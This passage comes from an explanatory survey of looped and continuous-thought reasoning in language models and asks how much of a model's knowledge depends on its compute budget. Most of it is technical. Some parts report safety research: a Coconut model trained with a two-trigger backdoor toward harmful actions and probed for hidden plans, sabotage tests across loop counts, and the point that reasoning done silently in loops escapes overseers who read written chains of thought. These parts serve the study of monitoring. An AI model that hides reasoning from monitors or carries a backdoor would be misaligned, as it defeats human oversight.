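The looped model learned this slowly. It first memorized the training questions and could answer them correctly without any trace of the intermediate answer. Much later, it learned to find the intermediate answer and could handle new combinations of facts that it had already seen in other combinations. It succeeded with facts that had never been combined in training only after it had almost perfected this.

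Both models were trained on the same facts and ran eight layers, but only one could answer the question. This is a problem for definitions based on serial depth. Depth limits how many lookups a model can do, but the model also needs the right fact in the layer where it has to use it.

### Longer chains, and chains that weren't there

Kohli and colleagues then tested whether more loops let a model follow longer chains than any in its training. They trained four-layer models with different numbers of loops, starting with short chains and adding longer ones as each model mastered them. The model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 facts. It struggled with longer chains at eight loops, but could follow up to 24 facts with more loops. Extra loops took the model trained with six loops from 13 facts to 17. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops.

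Eight loops of four layers make 32 layers, so a chain of 16 facts uses about two layers per fact, or half a loop. Real models can do more than one lookup per loop, although the *Frankenstein* example assumed only one.

Extra loops had a limited benefit on the longest chains. Each model's confidence in the right answer rose with the number of loops, peaked, and then fell. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough to switch the model to a wrong answer. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline. Feeding the prompt back in on every loop didn't prevent it in these models, which counts against the idea that Huginn is stable mainly because it does this.

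Kohli and colleagues also tried Huginn's rule of stopping once the prediction barely changes between loops, but the rule often stopped the model too early. The prediction could stay almost the same while the model still spread its probability over many answers. They got better results by also requiring a confident prediction. So a settled state isn't enough to show that a model knows something, since the settled prediction may still be uncertain.

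Their first attempt at this experiment seemed far more successful. Models trained on chains of up to 40 facts did well on chains of 80. To check this, the researchers took a 60-step question and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with states from another question. Only replacements near the end of the chain had much effect. In that dataset, the last few links often determined the answer almost completely, so the models had learned to ignore the rest. The researchers rebuilt the dataset so that every link was a permutation of the entities and the answer depended on the whole chain.

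Without that check, they would have credited the models with working out conclusions from 80 facts. Their experiments are small and use invented facts with one token per entity, but those restrictions let them find the mistake. Shortcuts like this are much harder to rule out in ordinary language.

### One set of weights at several loop counts

The experiments with invented biographies compared separately trained models. A cleaner test keeps the weights fixed and changes only the number of loops. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes two looped models released together, one of which allows this test.

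The released Inkling 2 Mini always uses three loops. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of its 24 layers repeat, so each token passes through 12 + (12 × 3) = 48 layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 3.4 billion out of 26.4 billion. Counting the repeated weights each time they run raises the 3.4 billion to 5.4 billion.

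Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes looping as a trick that makes the model behave as if it had more parameters. That description fits the model's reasoning but not its factual knowledge, since the model scores about the same as others of its size on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual accuracy.

The other model is for research, and its users can vary the number of loops. Thinking Machines used it to compare different loop counts:

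| What the company measured | Effect of more loops |
|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon | Rises from 16 seconds at one loop to 37 at three |
| Serial reasoning | Keeps improving up to ten loops |
| Use of long documents | Improves |
| Factual questions, on four benchmarks | No improvement |
| Written reasoning | Gets shorter but stays legible |

The model uses the same weights at every loop count, so it has the same facts stored. If some facts had become readable only after several loops, the factual scores should have risen. They didn't, so the first loop seems to be enough for the questions in those benchmarks. This is evidence about readability, which the 2-bit result did not provide.

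The time horizon more than doubles over the range where factual scores stay flat. Since a horizon requires the model to succeed only half the time, a definition of knowledge that allows only a low error rate ε would give a shorter horizon. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought.

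Ten loops is twice as many as the research model had in training. In most of Ouro's tests, scores peaked at or near the trained number of loops. A researcher who tested each model at its trained maximum would therefore estimate Ouro's ability about right but underestimate what the research model can work out.

The shorter written reasoning suggests that loops and tokens can partly replace each other within one model. If so, a model might need a longer written chain to reach the same conclusion with one loop than with three. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini writes about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B for the same score on its general index. This doesn't necessarily conflict with that idea, because it compares models from two different companies and doesn't show what happens when one model loops more.

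The text stays legible, which is reassuring for an overseer, but it shows only the steps the model still writes out. If the model now does some steps in its loops, a person can understand every word of its written reasoning and still miss those steps. Thinking Machines also tested the research model for sabotage in longer tasks and found no upward trend as the number of loops increased.

### Do stored facts need a budget?

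Together, these results suggest a simpler definition of knowledge than any of the six budgets:

> stored fact: the model knows it, whatever the number of loops
> conclusion: the model knows it at a given budget

This is appealing because a model that has memorized Percy Shelley's date of birth would know it at every loop setting, as most people would expect. Only answers the model has to work out, such as the sum of 32 numbers, would depend on the number of loops.

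"Whatever the number of loops" is too strong, however, because even a stored fact takes some computation to read out, and a single loop may not provide enough. Huginn's score on science recall nearly doubled between one loop and eight, although choosing between four answers involves more than recall. A safer claim is that reading out a stored fact takes a small number of loops, which a researcher can measure by finding where accuracy on simple factual questions levels off. For Thinking Machines' research model, accuracy seems to level off at one loop.

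The original *Frankenstein* question is easy to classify because its answer follows from three stored facts. The distinction is harder to apply to facts that a model can reach only through another fact.

Suppose a model's training text never gave Percy Shelley's year of birth under his own name. One document said that Mary Shelley's husband was born in 1792, and another said that Percy Shelley married Mary Shelley. To answer when Percy Shelley was born, the model has to go from Percy to Mary and then to her husband's year of birth. A second model that had read an ordinary biography could answer in one lookup. We can't tell from the question whether a model has to recall the year or infer it, because that depends on how the model stored it.

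The reverse also happened in Kohli and colleagues' experiment. In the first stage, the looped model correctly answered two-step training questions without finding the intermediate answer. At that point the answer was a stored fact. Later in training, the model worked out the answer to the same kind of question from two separate facts. Under the proposal, the answer would have to change category partway through training, even though the model's reply was correct both times.

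The eight-layer transformer raises a different difficulty. It had stored the facts that training kept apart and could answer direct questions about them, so the proposal counts them as known. But it couldn't use them as the second step in a chain of reasoning. On the view that an agent knows what it can act on, the model knows these facts for some purposes but not others. A longer run through different layers wouldn't necessarily fix this.

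As with the model that sorted biographies, a researcher can sometimes replace the intermediate result and see whether the answer changes to match. If it doesn't, the model has probably memorized the answer or is using a shortcut. Kohli and colleagues used a related method. They corrupted the first half of a question, then restored one state to see whether the right answer came back. These tests require the researcher to guess what the intermediate step is. The guess is easy with invented chains of facts but hard with the Percy Shelley example, where the researcher has no reason to suspect an intermediate step.

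The distinction is still useful for predicting what more loops will do. A developer who wants a model to know more dates of birth needs more parameters, or a search tool, as Thinking Machines recommends for Inkling 2 Mini. The distinction helps least with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the vault example, no training document says that this particular thief will tamper with this camera. The system has to work that out from what it knows about thieves, cameras and the plan in front of it. What its owners most want to hear about is therefore a conclusion, and whether the system knows it still depends on the budget.

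## Coconut: forward passes that produce no words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous thoughts with a method called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Coconut runs extra forward passes that produce no words, whereas a looped model does its extra computation within one pass. As a result, a token budget doesn't count most of Coconut's computation.

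### Replacing written steps with thoughts

A special marker after the question opens latent mode. Normally the output layer would now turn the last hidden state into a word. In latent mode the model skips that step and takes the hidden state itself, after the usual final rescaling, as its input at the next position. Each later pass does the same with its own last hidden state, until a second marker closes latent mode and the model starts writing:

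> question, opening marker → thought 1 → thought 2 → … → closing marker → written answer

Hao and colleagues tried two ways of ending latent mode, either letting a small trained classifier decide when to stop or stopping after a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they mostly used a fixed number. A person therefore chose the budget in their results, as with Huginn.

The model learns to use thoughts through a curriculum that starts from written solutions. Suppose a problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. With two thoughts for each written step, the training text changes like this:

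| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 1 | two thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 2 | four thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 3 | six thoughts, answer 70 |

The training loss covers only the words that remain, so the first two thoughts don't have to contain the number 30. Training rewards them only if they help the model predict what comes next.

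Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the scores matter mainly in comparison with one another. Besides GSM8K, they used two sets of logic puzzles built from statements such as "every dax is a wug". ProntoQA asks whether a conclusion is true or false. ProsQA, which they created, asks which of two categories something belongs to, and includes more dead ends. These are percentages of correct answers:

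| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only, in training and use | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same curriculum, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

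Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning on ProsQA but almost nine points lower on GSM8K. It also used far fewer tokens, about 14 on ProsQA compared with 49 for written reasoning. Other researchers have since closely reproduced Coconut's scores.

The last row shows that a model that went through the curriculum and then answered with no thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so most of the advantage on that test evidently came from the training schedule. Continuous thoughts did much better than the two substitutes on only one of the three tests, GSM8K.

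### What pause tokens can and can't add

Pause tokens add parallel computation but no serial depth. A ten-layer model applies a layer 60 times with either five pause tokens or five continuous thoughts. With pause tokens, no chain of dependent steps is longer than ten, and the software can process all six positions together because their inputs are available in advance. With continuous thoughts, all 60 steps can form a single chain, and the whole chain counts toward opaque serial depth.

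Extra positions are useful when a problem splits into independent parts. To find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, a model can check different triples at different positions and combine the results in a later layer. Extra positions can also help with problems that need several steps in a row. If a step takes three layers at one position but two when several positions share the work, the model can fit five steps into its ten layers instead of three. Extra positions don't add layers, so the whole sequence of steps must still fit within ten.

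On GSM8K, pause tokens without the curriculum scored 16.4%, no better than answering at once. With the curriculum they scored 24.1%, ten points behind Coconut, which used the same number of extra positions. This comparison is the best evidence in the original experiments that feeding the hidden state back into the model helps.

### Several branches in one vector

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut runs a breadth-first search by holding several possibilities in each thought vector. This kind of search explores every branch one step at a time instead of following one branch to its end.

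The researchers ended latent mode early and read the probabilities the model gave to each possible next concept. In one puzzle about Alex, after one latent thought, the model spread its probability over four categories that Alex directly belonged to, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from one of the other three. A model that had written "lempus" would have started down the wrong branch. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after one thought than after two.

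Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer can search this way. The task is to decide which of two nodes in a directed graph can be reached from a starting node. They construct a two-layer transformer that solves it with D continuous thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes. After c thoughts, the state is:

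> tᶜ = (sum of the vectors of all nodes reachable within c steps) / √(number of those nodes)

The prompt lists each edge as a source, a target and an edge marker. The first layer copies the source and target onto the marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it already contains and adds that edge's target. The feed-forward network then removes other nodes that have small weights and makes the remaining weights equal.

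One example is a graph with the edges A→B, A→C, A→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, where the question is whether A leads to F or to H. Each node has its own direction in the vector space, at right angles to all the others, so the overlap between the thought and a node's direction measures how much of that node the thought contains.

| Thoughts | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each | Overlap with F | Overlap with H |
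|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

After three thoughts, the model compares the two options with its vector and answers F. After two, it has no basis for choosing. A model that writes one node at a time could also get there in three steps, through C, E and F, but only if it picks C first. If it picks B or D, it reaches a dead end and has to go back.

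The best known upper bound on the number of steps written reasoning needs for this task is proportional to n², where n is the number of nodes in the graph. Zhu, Hao and colleagues leave a matching lower bound to future work, so their theorem doesn't prove that written reasoning must be slower. Their construction also needs a hidden state whose width grows with the vocabulary, because each node has its own direction.

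Two-layer models trained from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps were almost always right when they used continuous thoughts. Models that wrote out their reasoning were right about 75% of the time with two layers and 83% with twelve, where guessing gives 50%. When producing the first thought, the continuous-thought models gave about 50 times as much attention to edges they could follow as to edges they couldn't. They also favoured nodes on the search frontier, especially those on the right path. This preference persisted when training rewarded a randomly chosen frontier node.

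### Three candidates and no choice

After one thought in the example, the vector contains B, C and D in equal amounts, but only C leads to F. Does the model know that C is the right choice?

Under the general form of the definition, the model doesn't know that the answer is C. If the output layer had to pick one of the three, it would be right a third of the time. Finding C in the hidden state with a probe wouldn't show that the model knows the answer, because the same kind of probe would also find B and D. A researcher who counted C as known on that evidence would have to count the wrong answers as known too.

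The same vector is a complete and correct answer to another question, namely which nodes A reaches in one step. So the model knows the set without knowing which member it needs. Someone who knows that a meeting is on Monday, Tuesday or Friday likewise knows something true and useful without knowing the day.

At the end of the search, knowing the set is enough because the model only has to check which of the question's two options, F or H, is in the vector. If the question were which node is farthest from A, the third thought alone wouldn't be enough, since all six nodes have the same weight. The model could still compare that thought with the second one, which doesn't contain F. What the model can be said to know therefore depends on the form of the question as well as the number of thoughts.

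### What written and latent thought each do cheaply

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a problem as a graph of small operations, some of which depend on the results of others. A model that writes its reasoning can work through the graph one operation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the graph's size. Continuous thoughts or loops allow a model to do all the operations at one level of the graph at once, so the number of iterations grows only with the graph's depth. The earlier example of composing 1,024 permutations in ten loops works this way.

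They state the gap using classes of circuits. TCᵏ contains the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve in a depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ, where n is the length of the input:

> (log n)ᵏ latent iterations: exactly TCᵏ
> (log n)ᵏ written steps: at most TCᵏ⁻¹

Under the standard assumption that TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, latent reasoning can solve some problems in that many iterations that written reasoning can't solve in the same number of steps. The model has to be wider to do this, much as a parallel computer uses more processors to save time. The proof lets the number of parameters grow with the size of the graph and allows a different model for each input length.

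Randomness gives written reasoning an advantage over latent reasoning. The software samples each written token, so a model can carry out a randomized algorithm in its chain of thought. For example, it can estimate how many assignments satisfy a logical formula by writing down random ones and counting how many work. Continuous thoughts and loops are deterministic until the model writes a token. Xu and Sato prove that, for some counting problems, written reasoning gives reliable estimates in a polynomial number of steps and latent reasoning doesn't. The proof assumes that randomness helps with such problems. It also depends on how they define latent reasoning, since a developer could presumably add random noise to the hidden states.

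They ran their experiments with looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut. On graphs with 32 nodes, a looped model answered 99.0% of connectivity questions correctly after six loops. A model with written reasoning got 88.2% right with 32 steps and 100% with 64.

### Taking the thoughts away

These theorems show what a model could do with continuous thoughts. Researchers test what trained models do with them by removing or replacing the thoughts and checking whether the answers change.

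In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained GPT-2 and three newer models with Coconut on ProsQA, then made them answer without the latent thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them. When the researchers decoded the thoughts, the final answer was the strongest candidate from start to finish. In a model with written reasoning, the strongest candidate was the next correct step, and the final answer overtook it only at the end. The researchers conclude that Coconut models find the answer in the first pass and copy it through the thoughts. These models therefore know the answer at a budget of one forward pass, and the later passes add almost nothing.

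Models trained from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with thoughts and 13.8% without. This fits the graph theorem, which also concerns small models built for one task. It also suggests that using the thoughts is hindered by pretraining on ordinary text, which teaches models to commit to one word in their last layers. But 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so these models were probably failing to name either option. Some of the drop may occur because removing the thoughts puts a model in a situation it never encountered in training.

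Replacing the thoughts avoids part of this problem. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU exam questions, swapping the reasoning for one question with the reasoning for another. With written reasoning, the swap cut LLaMA 3's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. With continuous thoughts, its accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Across the four models, between 8% and 23% of answers changed after the thoughts were swapped, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

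This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained the models to use thoughts on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, then tested them on exam questions. Many of those questions are factual, so a model that can recall the answer doesn't need to use the thoughts.

*CALR* (2026) shows why the choice of replacement matters when testing whether latent vectors hold a model's reasoning. It tested a continuous reasoner from a related line of work that represents written steps as images of text. Removing or randomizing the latent vectors cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but vectors taken from a different problem gave 0.42, and one constant vector gave 0.43. The model needed something familiar in those positions, but its content barely affected accuracy, so the drop to 0.01 doesn't show that the vectors held the reasoning. Similarly, *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that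 in each of four models that reason about pictures, at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged.

Arithmetic is the main exception. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that removing the thoughts made most of its models much worse at arithmetic, and concluded that the need for thoughts depends on the task. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing early thoughts sharply reduced performance. It also reports that transplanting thoughts between problems moved the answers toward the donor problem more reliably than transplanting text did. The transplant result is much stronger than a drop after removal, because an unfamiliar input could make a model fail but would be unlikely to move its answers in a predicted direction.

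### A chess model that ignores its thoughts

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its continuous thoughts. Kshirsagar fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chess positions with written explanations in five sections, then used Coconut's curriculum to replace the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for legal moves and larger rewards for better ones. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the model chose the best move only about 10% of the time throughout.

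Kshirsagar then changed the four thoughts in several ways, before and after the reinforcement learning, and counted legal moves on the same 100 positions. A repeat run of the final model with its thoughts unchanged scored 58% rather than 61%, because of small numerical differences.

| What filled the four positions | Legal moves before (%) | Legal moves after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
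| One fixed average vector | 48 | 58 |
| Random noise of the usual size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding symbols | 39 | 53 |
| All zeros | 1 | 9 |

The model played as many legal moves with an average vector or random noise as with its own thoughts, even though neither substitute contains information about the board. Performance collapsed only with the zeros, and the model had never received an input like that. In a repeat with 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts caused a small but real drop in performance, while replacing them still caused no drop. Kshirsagar concludes that the training improved the weights and that the model doesn't use its thoughts when it plays.

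The evidence is good for this model, but the model could have done its reasoning in words. It still wrote three of the five sections, on captures, threats and improvements, between its thoughts and its move. The study also can't show that continuous thoughts improved the weights, since pause tokens on the same schedule might have worked as well, as they did on ProsQA.

### Early answers and readable steps

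Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped models after zero to six thoughts and recorded the answer each time. They tested Coconut and CODI, a similar method that trains a latent reasoner alongside one that writes and pulls their hidden states together. On one GSM8K problem whose answer is 55, Coconut gave these answers:

| Thoughts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
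|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 85 | 85 | 55 | 165 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The model is right after two thoughts, wrong after three and right again from four onward. If a researcher counts the first correct answer, the model knows the answer at a budget of two thoughts, although its answer isn't stable until four.

On GSM8K, the models typically settled on their final answer after half to two-thirds of their thoughts. On the logic puzzles, they usually had it before the first thought. Stopping a model early shows when an answer becomes available, but not how the later thoughts would have gone if the model had continued. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a step-by-step study of the same two methods, similarly distinguishes between an early signal of the answer and the model's commitment to it, since the first can appear without the second.

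The GSM8K thoughts were surprisingly readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output layer to each thought, took the ten highest-ranked tokens, and searched them for the steps of a known correct solution in the right order. For example, in the crossword and sudoku problem, Coconut's thoughts gave 30, then 40, then 70. With numbers from the question counted as found, the search recovered a full correct solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut got right and 71% of those that CODI got right. For problems they got wrong, the rates were 36% and 24%. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five random solutions to other problems of the same length, they found at least one in only 7% and 2% of cases.

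The comparison with random solutions shows that ten tokens per thought don't match just any solution. But it doesn't show that the model used the 30 and the 40 to get to 70. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* argues that readouts of this kind aren't specific enough to establish how a model works. An intervention would be more convincing, such as replacing the trace of 40 with 50 and checking whether the answer becomes 80. The search also needs a known solution, so it can't find unexpected reasoning. Its success rate for Coconut fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems.

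### A probe for bad intentions

An overseer may not need to translate a thought if a probe can detect whether something is wrong with it. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained GPT-2 with Coconut on short stories that pose a moral choice. Training examples with only the first trigger in the prompt contained reasoning toward harm but ended in a decent action. Examples with both triggers ended in a harmful action. The second trigger alone had no effect.

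With only the first trigger, the trained model gave decent answers 91.7% of the time, close to the 94.2% with no trigger. With both triggers, it did so only 12.4% of the time. Ramjee trained linear probes to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, then tested whether they could separate prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with none. Although the outputs for these last two groups looked alike, a probe on the first thought was right 89.4% of the time. A probe on the sixth thought was right 58.3% of the time, not far above chance. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the harm early and then suppresses it, so monitors should watch the early thoughts.

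A simpler explanation is that the probe could be detecting traces of the first trigger, which fade as the model moves on to its answer. In both the training pair and the test pair, the two kinds of prompt differ in whether they contain that trigger. Training the same model with a harmless trigger as well, and checking that the probe ignores it, would help to show whether the probe detects a plan or only traces of the trigger. The study shows that thoughts carry information that does not appear in the output, but it is less clear whether that information amounts to a plan.

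### Looped successors

Methods derived directly from Coconut fell behind written reasoning as models grew. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report that the best of the earlier methods they compared matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but trailed it by 9.2 points on a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Their method, LOTUS, combines padding with loops. It inserts 150 latent positions after the question and runs the whole model over all of them repeatedly, adding each round's result to the next round's input. On GSM8K, LOTUS scored 70.0%, against 71.5% for written reasoning. When the written solutions were in full sentences, LOTUS scored 68.1%, against 68.4% for written reasoning, and completed the reasoning step almost seven times as fast.

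Unlike Coconut, LOTUS trains each latent position to predict a particular token of the written solution through the model's own output layer. As a result, the output layer ranks the correct token first at 70.9% of those positions. The positions are readable partly because of this training, and showing that the answer depends on their readable content would require swapping or transplanting the latent states. Without the extra training signal, accuracy fell to 63.3%.

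The same trained model, run for different numbers of rounds, gives a curve like those of the other looped models:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 22.7 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Accuracy peaks at six rounds, the number used in training. LOTUS needs the later rounds for most of its correct answers, unlike the Coconut models that had their answer to a logic puzzle before the first thought.

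## Fixed-point models and puzzle solvers: answers as resting states

LOTUS did best at the number of rounds its developers trained it for. Some networks have no such number, because training shapes the state in which the iteration settles, however many rounds that takes. The settled-state definition fits these networks best. Under that definition, a model knows what it can answer once another loop would no longer change its state.

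### Solving for the last state

When a network applies the same layer over and over, its hidden state often approaches a fixed point, a state that another application leaves unchanged. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, proposed finding that state directly. If x is the input and f is the repeated layer, the hidden state is the z that satisfies:

> z = f(z, x)

An output layer then decodes z as usual. Any method for solving equations can find z. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which estimates from recent steps how the gap between z and f(z, x) changes with z. It stops when the gap falls below a chosen tolerance.

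A model with one variable shows how this works. Let f(z, x) = 0.5z + x, with x = 3. The fixed point is 6, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. Starting at 0 and repeatedly applying f gives 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, halving the distance to 6 each time. Newton's method uses the slope of the gap between f(z, x) and z to predict where the gap will be zero. Here the gap is a linear function of z, so the method reaches 6 in one step. A damped solver moves only part of the way from z to f(z, x) at each step.

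| Solver, starting from 0 | Steps to get within 0.01 of 6 | Value reached |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 1 | 6 |
| Applying f repeatedly | 10 | 5.994 |
| Moving halfway to f(z, x) each time | 23 | 5.992 |

Nobody can say how many steps this model needs to reach its answer without naming a solver.

Training doesn't depend on the solver either. Suppose the 0.5 is a learned weight w, so that z = wz + x. Differentiating both sides with respect to w and rearranging gives:

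> dz/dw = z / (1 − w) = 6 / 0.5 = 12

The formula contains the resting state and the weight but none of the steps in between, so the software never has to store those steps. In a real network, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix. Bai and colleagues used this method, called implicit differentiation, to cut memory use by up to 88%. Their equilibrium transformer predicted Wikipedia text about as well as an ordinary one of similar size, though it took longer to run.

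They describe the output as "agnostic" to the choice of solver. If so, the number of steps is a property of the solver, and what the model knows depends only on its weights and the question. This is the strongest case for the settled-state definition, because the other five budgets all depend on how the computation was done.

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) points out that the number of steps depends on the network and the difficulty of the input as well as on the solver. The equation z = 0.9z + 0.6 has the same solution, 6, but applying it repeatedly takes 61 steps instead of 10. With the same solver, the number of steps can show which questions are hard for a model, but it still isn't needed to state the model's answer.

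### Two small models with nested loops

The best-known puzzle solvers of 2025 were designed partly to avoid settling too soon. In June of that year, Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a low-level module runs for several steps while the state of a high-level module stays fixed. The high-level module then updates once, which pushes the low-level module out of the state it had settled into, and the cycle repeats. The outer loop runs a series of segments, each made up of several of these cycles, and passes the state from one segment to the next. Training scores the prediction at the end of each segment.

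Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million parameters. It alternately refines a hidden state and its current answer.

Researchers test these models mainly on three sets of puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme contains Sudokus selected for difficulty. In Maze-Hard, the model must find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. In ARC-AGI-1, it gets a few examples of a change to a coloured grid and must apply the same change to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. After training on about 1,000 Sudokus and altered copies of them, HRM solved 55.0% of the test Sudokus and TRM solved 74.7%. A version of TRM that replaced attention with a simpler way of mixing information between cells solved about 87%.

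The outer loop seems to do most of the work. Ge and Liao recount an experiment that replaced HRM's two modules with one module of the same total size, which did about as well on Sudoku. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, built up a similar model one ingredient at a time:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|
| 42 different layer blocks, run once | 2.6 |
| 2 blocks, repeated 21 times | 32.6 |
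| 16 times as many repeats, with training after each segment | 74.7 |
| Separate inner and outer states added | 76.5 |
| Learned halting added during training | 84.8 |

The separate states added less than two points. The jump to 74.7% came from two changes made together, longer runs and more frequent training signals, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

Researchers disagree about what the loops do. Ge and Liao write that HRM is "genuinely refining" its answers, since its intermediate Sudoku grids break fewer and fewer rules. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the error falls smoothly when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single hard puzzle it usually stays flat for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once. They conclude that HRM is guessing. The sudden drop is good evidence that the answer doesn't improve steadily,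 but the hidden state could still make progress that the decoded grid doesn't show.

### Stopping when the state stops moving

HRM and TRM use learned halting units. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, removed the halting unit and the hierarchy. Their model, FPRM, repeats one block and stops when the relative gap is small enough:

> largest entry of |z − f(z, x)| ÷ largest entry of |f(z, x)| < 0.1

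Repeated updates can make a state bounce around a fixed point forever. For example, the update z → −z + 3 has a fixed point at 1.5, but applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. Moving only halfway to the new value reaches 1.5 in one step. FPRM therefore damps its updates by taking smaller steps whenever the gap stops shrinking. This damping doesn't change the fixed points.

Several models followed the same idea in 2026. The Attractor Model in *Solve the Loop* (2026) makes a first guess and then solves for a fixed point. During training, its first guesses move close to the fixed point, so the solver soon needs only the minimum number of iterations. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026) keep every hidden vector at length one so that the state can't grow without limit. Their model stops when the next update would turn no vector by more than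 about 8 degrees. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) put the answer directly in the state. For each empty Sudoku cell, their model, GFPR, stores a probability for each digit, along with some scratch values, so a researcher can read the current answer after any step without a separate decoder.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Sudoku-Extreme (%) | Maze-Hard (%) | ARC-AGI-1, two tries (%) |
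|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 |
| TRM | 7 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 |
| Attractor Model | 27 | 91.4 | 93.1 | – |
| FPRM | 7 | 94.2 | 87.0 | 47.5 |
| Spherical model | 7 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 47.4 |
| GFPR | 7 | 95.1 | 92.0 | – |

Small differences in this table mean little. Movahedi and colleagues got only 71.4% when they tried to reproduce the Attractor Model's Sudoku score, and Zela and colleagues got about 78% when they retrained FPRM. The spherical model was also trained on five times as many distinct Sudokus.

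Huang and colleagues start each training run of their Equilibrium Reasoner from a random state and add a little noise at every step, so that the model learns to reach the right answer from many different states. Training used at most 16 rounds. With 64 rounds at test time, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 86.4% to 93.0%. Running the model from 128 random starts and keeping the run whose state moved least at the end raised accuracy to 99.8%.

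Zela and colleagues also repeated the one-variable experiment on a trained network, keeping the spherical model's weights and changing only the solver. With the usual damped solver, the model halted on Sudokus after a median of 435 steps, with 95.9% accuracy. With Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to predict the resting point, the median was 37 steps and accuracy was 95.3%. These medians exclude puzzles on which the model didn't halt within 1,000 steps, which were 25% with the damped solver and under 5% with Anderson. Even so, if a researcher reported 435 steps as the budget at which this model knows the solution, that number would mostly reflect the choice of solver.

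### Finishing before the halting rule fires

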